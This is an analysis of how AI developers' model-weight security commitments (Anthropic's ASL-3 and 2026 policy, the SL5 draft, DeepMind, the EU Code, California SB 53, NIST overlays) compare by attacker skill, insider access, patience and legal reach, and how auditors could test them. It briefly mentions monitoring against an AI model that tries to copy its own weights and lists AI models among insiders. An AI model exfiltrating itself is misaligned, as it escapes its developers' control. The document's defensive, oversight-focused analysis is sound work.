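Anthropic handles California's requirements in a separate compliance framework, according to a footnote in its 2026 policy. The company's legal obligations are therefore in a different document from its ambitious recommendations. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that this framework is weaker and contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. That would be a significant gap for weight security, because staff use the most capable models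 inside the company, sometimes before anyone outside can.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lists as an open question how far companies can monitor staff in states with strict privacy rules, such as California and Illinois. A company in California may thus have to describe its protection against internal parties while state law limits how closely it can monitor them.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. If the audit standard is a company's own framework, the auditor can confirm that the company followed the framework without finding out whether the framework covers the people most likely to steal the weights.

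### NIST's overlays

SP 800-53 is NIST's large general catalogue of security controls. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system by selecting controls and filling in details. The SL5 draft is written as an overlay on SP 800-53, although a private task force produced it.

On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed its AI overlays project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The new name follows an executive order that tells US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The change doesn't mean that NIST is now writing rules for a more powerful kind of system.

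The project proposes five overlays: for using generative models, for using and fine-tuning predictive models, for single AI agents, for groups of agents, and for developers. NIST lists model weights among the components the overlays will cover, but it proposes no separate overlay for them. The developer overlay seems the most likely to include weight protection. So far NIST has published a concept paper and an annotated outline of the predictive overlay, so a company can't yet claim to meet a NIST standard for weight security.

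### The texts compared by attribute

In the table, "named" means a text states or clearly implies that security should address an attribute, up to the limit given. "Excluded" means the text rules the attribute out, and "silent" means it does neither. The entries are judgements because none of these texts is organised by attribute.

| Text | Skill | Insider access | Patience | Legal reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
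| Anthropic's ASL-3 (2025) | Named; targeted state attacks excluded | Named for staff who can't reach weight systems; excluded for the rest | Silent | Silent |
| Anthropic's advice to the industry on automated research (2026) | Named, up to leading states | Named, up to the chief executive | Named through SL4, up to about a year | Silent |
| Google DeepMind's SL2 commitment (2025) | Named, up to one professional | Excluded | Excluded beyond several weeks | Silent |
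| SL5 draft (2026) | Named, up to the most capable states | Named, including AI models | Named, up to years | Silent |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Named for non-state outsiders; each company decides about states | Named | Silent | Silent |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Named, with no limit stated | Named, with no limit stated | Silent | Silent; "unauthorised" may exclude court orders |
| NIST's overlay project | Silent so far | Silent so far | Silent so far | Silent so far |

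The table omits OpenAI because Nevo found no commitment to compare. It omits Illinois because the state's audit provision concerns who audits a company, not which attackers the company should stop.

None of the texts mentions legal reach, perhaps partly because a company can't promise to defy its own courts. But a company could still state which foreign governments have power over its hosts and whether those hosts hold any keys. Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether the company has dealt with this risk or never considered it.

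Attacker patience is the other attribute these texts cover poorly. Those that borrow RAND's categories also adopt the time limits that come with them. The others list groups of people, which doesn't show how long each group would be willing to wait.

### Who checks the claim

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the company met ASL-3. The company also had to plan for independent testing and for audits that sampled whether its controls worked. The 2026 policy keeps some outside checks, but with limits that affect weight security:

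- About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The policy says that this review covers procedure, "not substantive outcomes".
- Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Outside reviewers must examine it only if it covers models that can automate AI research and the public version omits information important to judging the risk, or if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for a review.
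- Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and must have experience of testing models for dangerous abilities. The policy doesn't require experience of information security.

A reviewer could follow all of these rules and still be unable to judge whether an administrator could bypass dual authorisation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also places model weight security in an appendix on monitoring the company's own AI models. Such monitoring helps against a model that tries to copy itself, but it is only part of the protection needed against a dishonest engineer or a foreign state.

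The blogger thezvi makes a broader objection in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic has replaced lists of required controls with a duty to make a good argument for safety, but "They decide what is a good argument." Anthropic says fixed lists for future models proved too rigid. It also concedes that companies may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment, and recommends that third parties judge the arguments. Mathur reports that in November 2026 Amodei called for laws requiring testing by government agencies or licensed organisations. Both sides therefore largely agree that a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own safety arguments, although Anthropic mostly still judges its own.

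The SL5 draft has the same problem at a higher level. It bases its building requirements on ICD 705, the US intelligence directive for rooms where officials handle highly classified material. The government accredits those rooms, but under the draft a company's chief security officer or site security manager would certify the company's own. It leaves open whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

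Who can best assess a developer's security probably depends on the attacker attribute. Self-certification is least reliable for insider access, because the person who signs the certificate is an insider and is partly responsible for any mistake they admit. Government accreditors are more independent of the company and may know more about foreign spies, but they are poorly placed to assess legal reach, because their own government may be among those that could demand the weights. Commercial auditors are separate from both the company and the government, but they depend on clients for income and can't imitate attacks by the strongest states.

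### What an outsider can conclude from a claimed level

A company that announces it meets ASL-3, as Anthropic defined it in May 2025, implies that it believes it is well protected against criminal groups and against employees who have no way to access the weights. The announcement does not imply that the company meets RAND's SL3, would stop an engineer with access, or could withstand a state that targeted it. ASL-3 covered more insiders before 14 May 2025, so the date of the announcement matters.

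A claim of SL2 or SL3 makes the intended attacker clearer, but the company could mean that it has the measures on RAND's list, that it has tested them, or only that it is aiming for the level. "Generally aligned with SL3" is a weaker claim still, since the company could lack a measure needed to stop that attacker.

A developer can make a sincere claim about its security while its systems still have many flaws. More than a year after activating ASL-3, Anthropic said it had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number Amodei described as typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. Many of these issues may have been trivial or out of thieves' reach, but a company that had certified its systems a year earlier would have done so without knowing about many of them. Anthropic says it can't assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

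A level is therefore most useful for identifying attackers it does not cover. If a company's documents exclude sophisticated insiders, a customer worried about them knows to ask for more protection. If the documents don't mention an attribute, the customer can't tell whether the level covers it.

### What an auditor would have to test

**Skill.** An audit report should state what the testers were allowed to use. If ASL-3 excludes attacks that use new chains of zero-days, a successful test with such a chain doesn't refute a developer's claim to meet ASL-3. A failed attack with ordinary tools also doesn't show that the developer could stop a state. For the higher security levels, Nevo proposes quarterly exercises run by US intelligence and military agencies, using zero-days, physical intrusion and insider credentials. Companies would have to fix serious findings quickly. He argues that commercial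 testers can't reproduce state techniques.

**Insider access.** An auditor should begin by listing and counting the people and automated accounts that can access the weights, including everyone who can request access. The list should come from the systems that process the weights, not from an organisation chart. If a company has 3,000 employees and 200 of them are on the list, an ASL-3 claim covers the other 2,800, who are least able to steal the weights.

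The auditor should next look at past approvals. If 1 per cent of approvals were improper, a random sample of 60 would miss all of them 55 per cent of the time. A sample of about 300 would bring that below 5 per cent. Full copies of the weights should be rare enough for the auditor to check every one.

To test defenses against patient attackers, an auditor can look for traces of a slow attack, starting with old permissions, dormant accounts and long-approved programs. With the security chief's agreement, the auditor could also plant a harmless marked component and measure how long the staff take to find it. Where audits are annual, as in Illinois, one year's auditor can keep digital fingerprints of the important machines, and the next year's auditor can ask the company to explain every difference, including those that look routine.

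Once lawyers have listed who could be legally ordered to hand over the weights or keys, the auditor should check whether each host must tell the developer about an order or may be forbidden to. The auditor could then send a host a staged order, with its management's consent, to see what its staff would hand over. If they handed over only unreadable disks, that would be good evidence that encryption works as intended. The audit should produce a list of the governments against which the company claims no protection.

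Auditing also adds to insider risk. Amodei's proposals include embedded evaluators with access similar to employees', and any evaluator who could copy the weights would be another insider. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupt, adding five evaluators to a group of 20 raises the chance of at least one corrupt member from 18 to 22 per cent. Evaluators should therefore use the same narrow interfaces as researchers, and dual authorisation should apply to them too.
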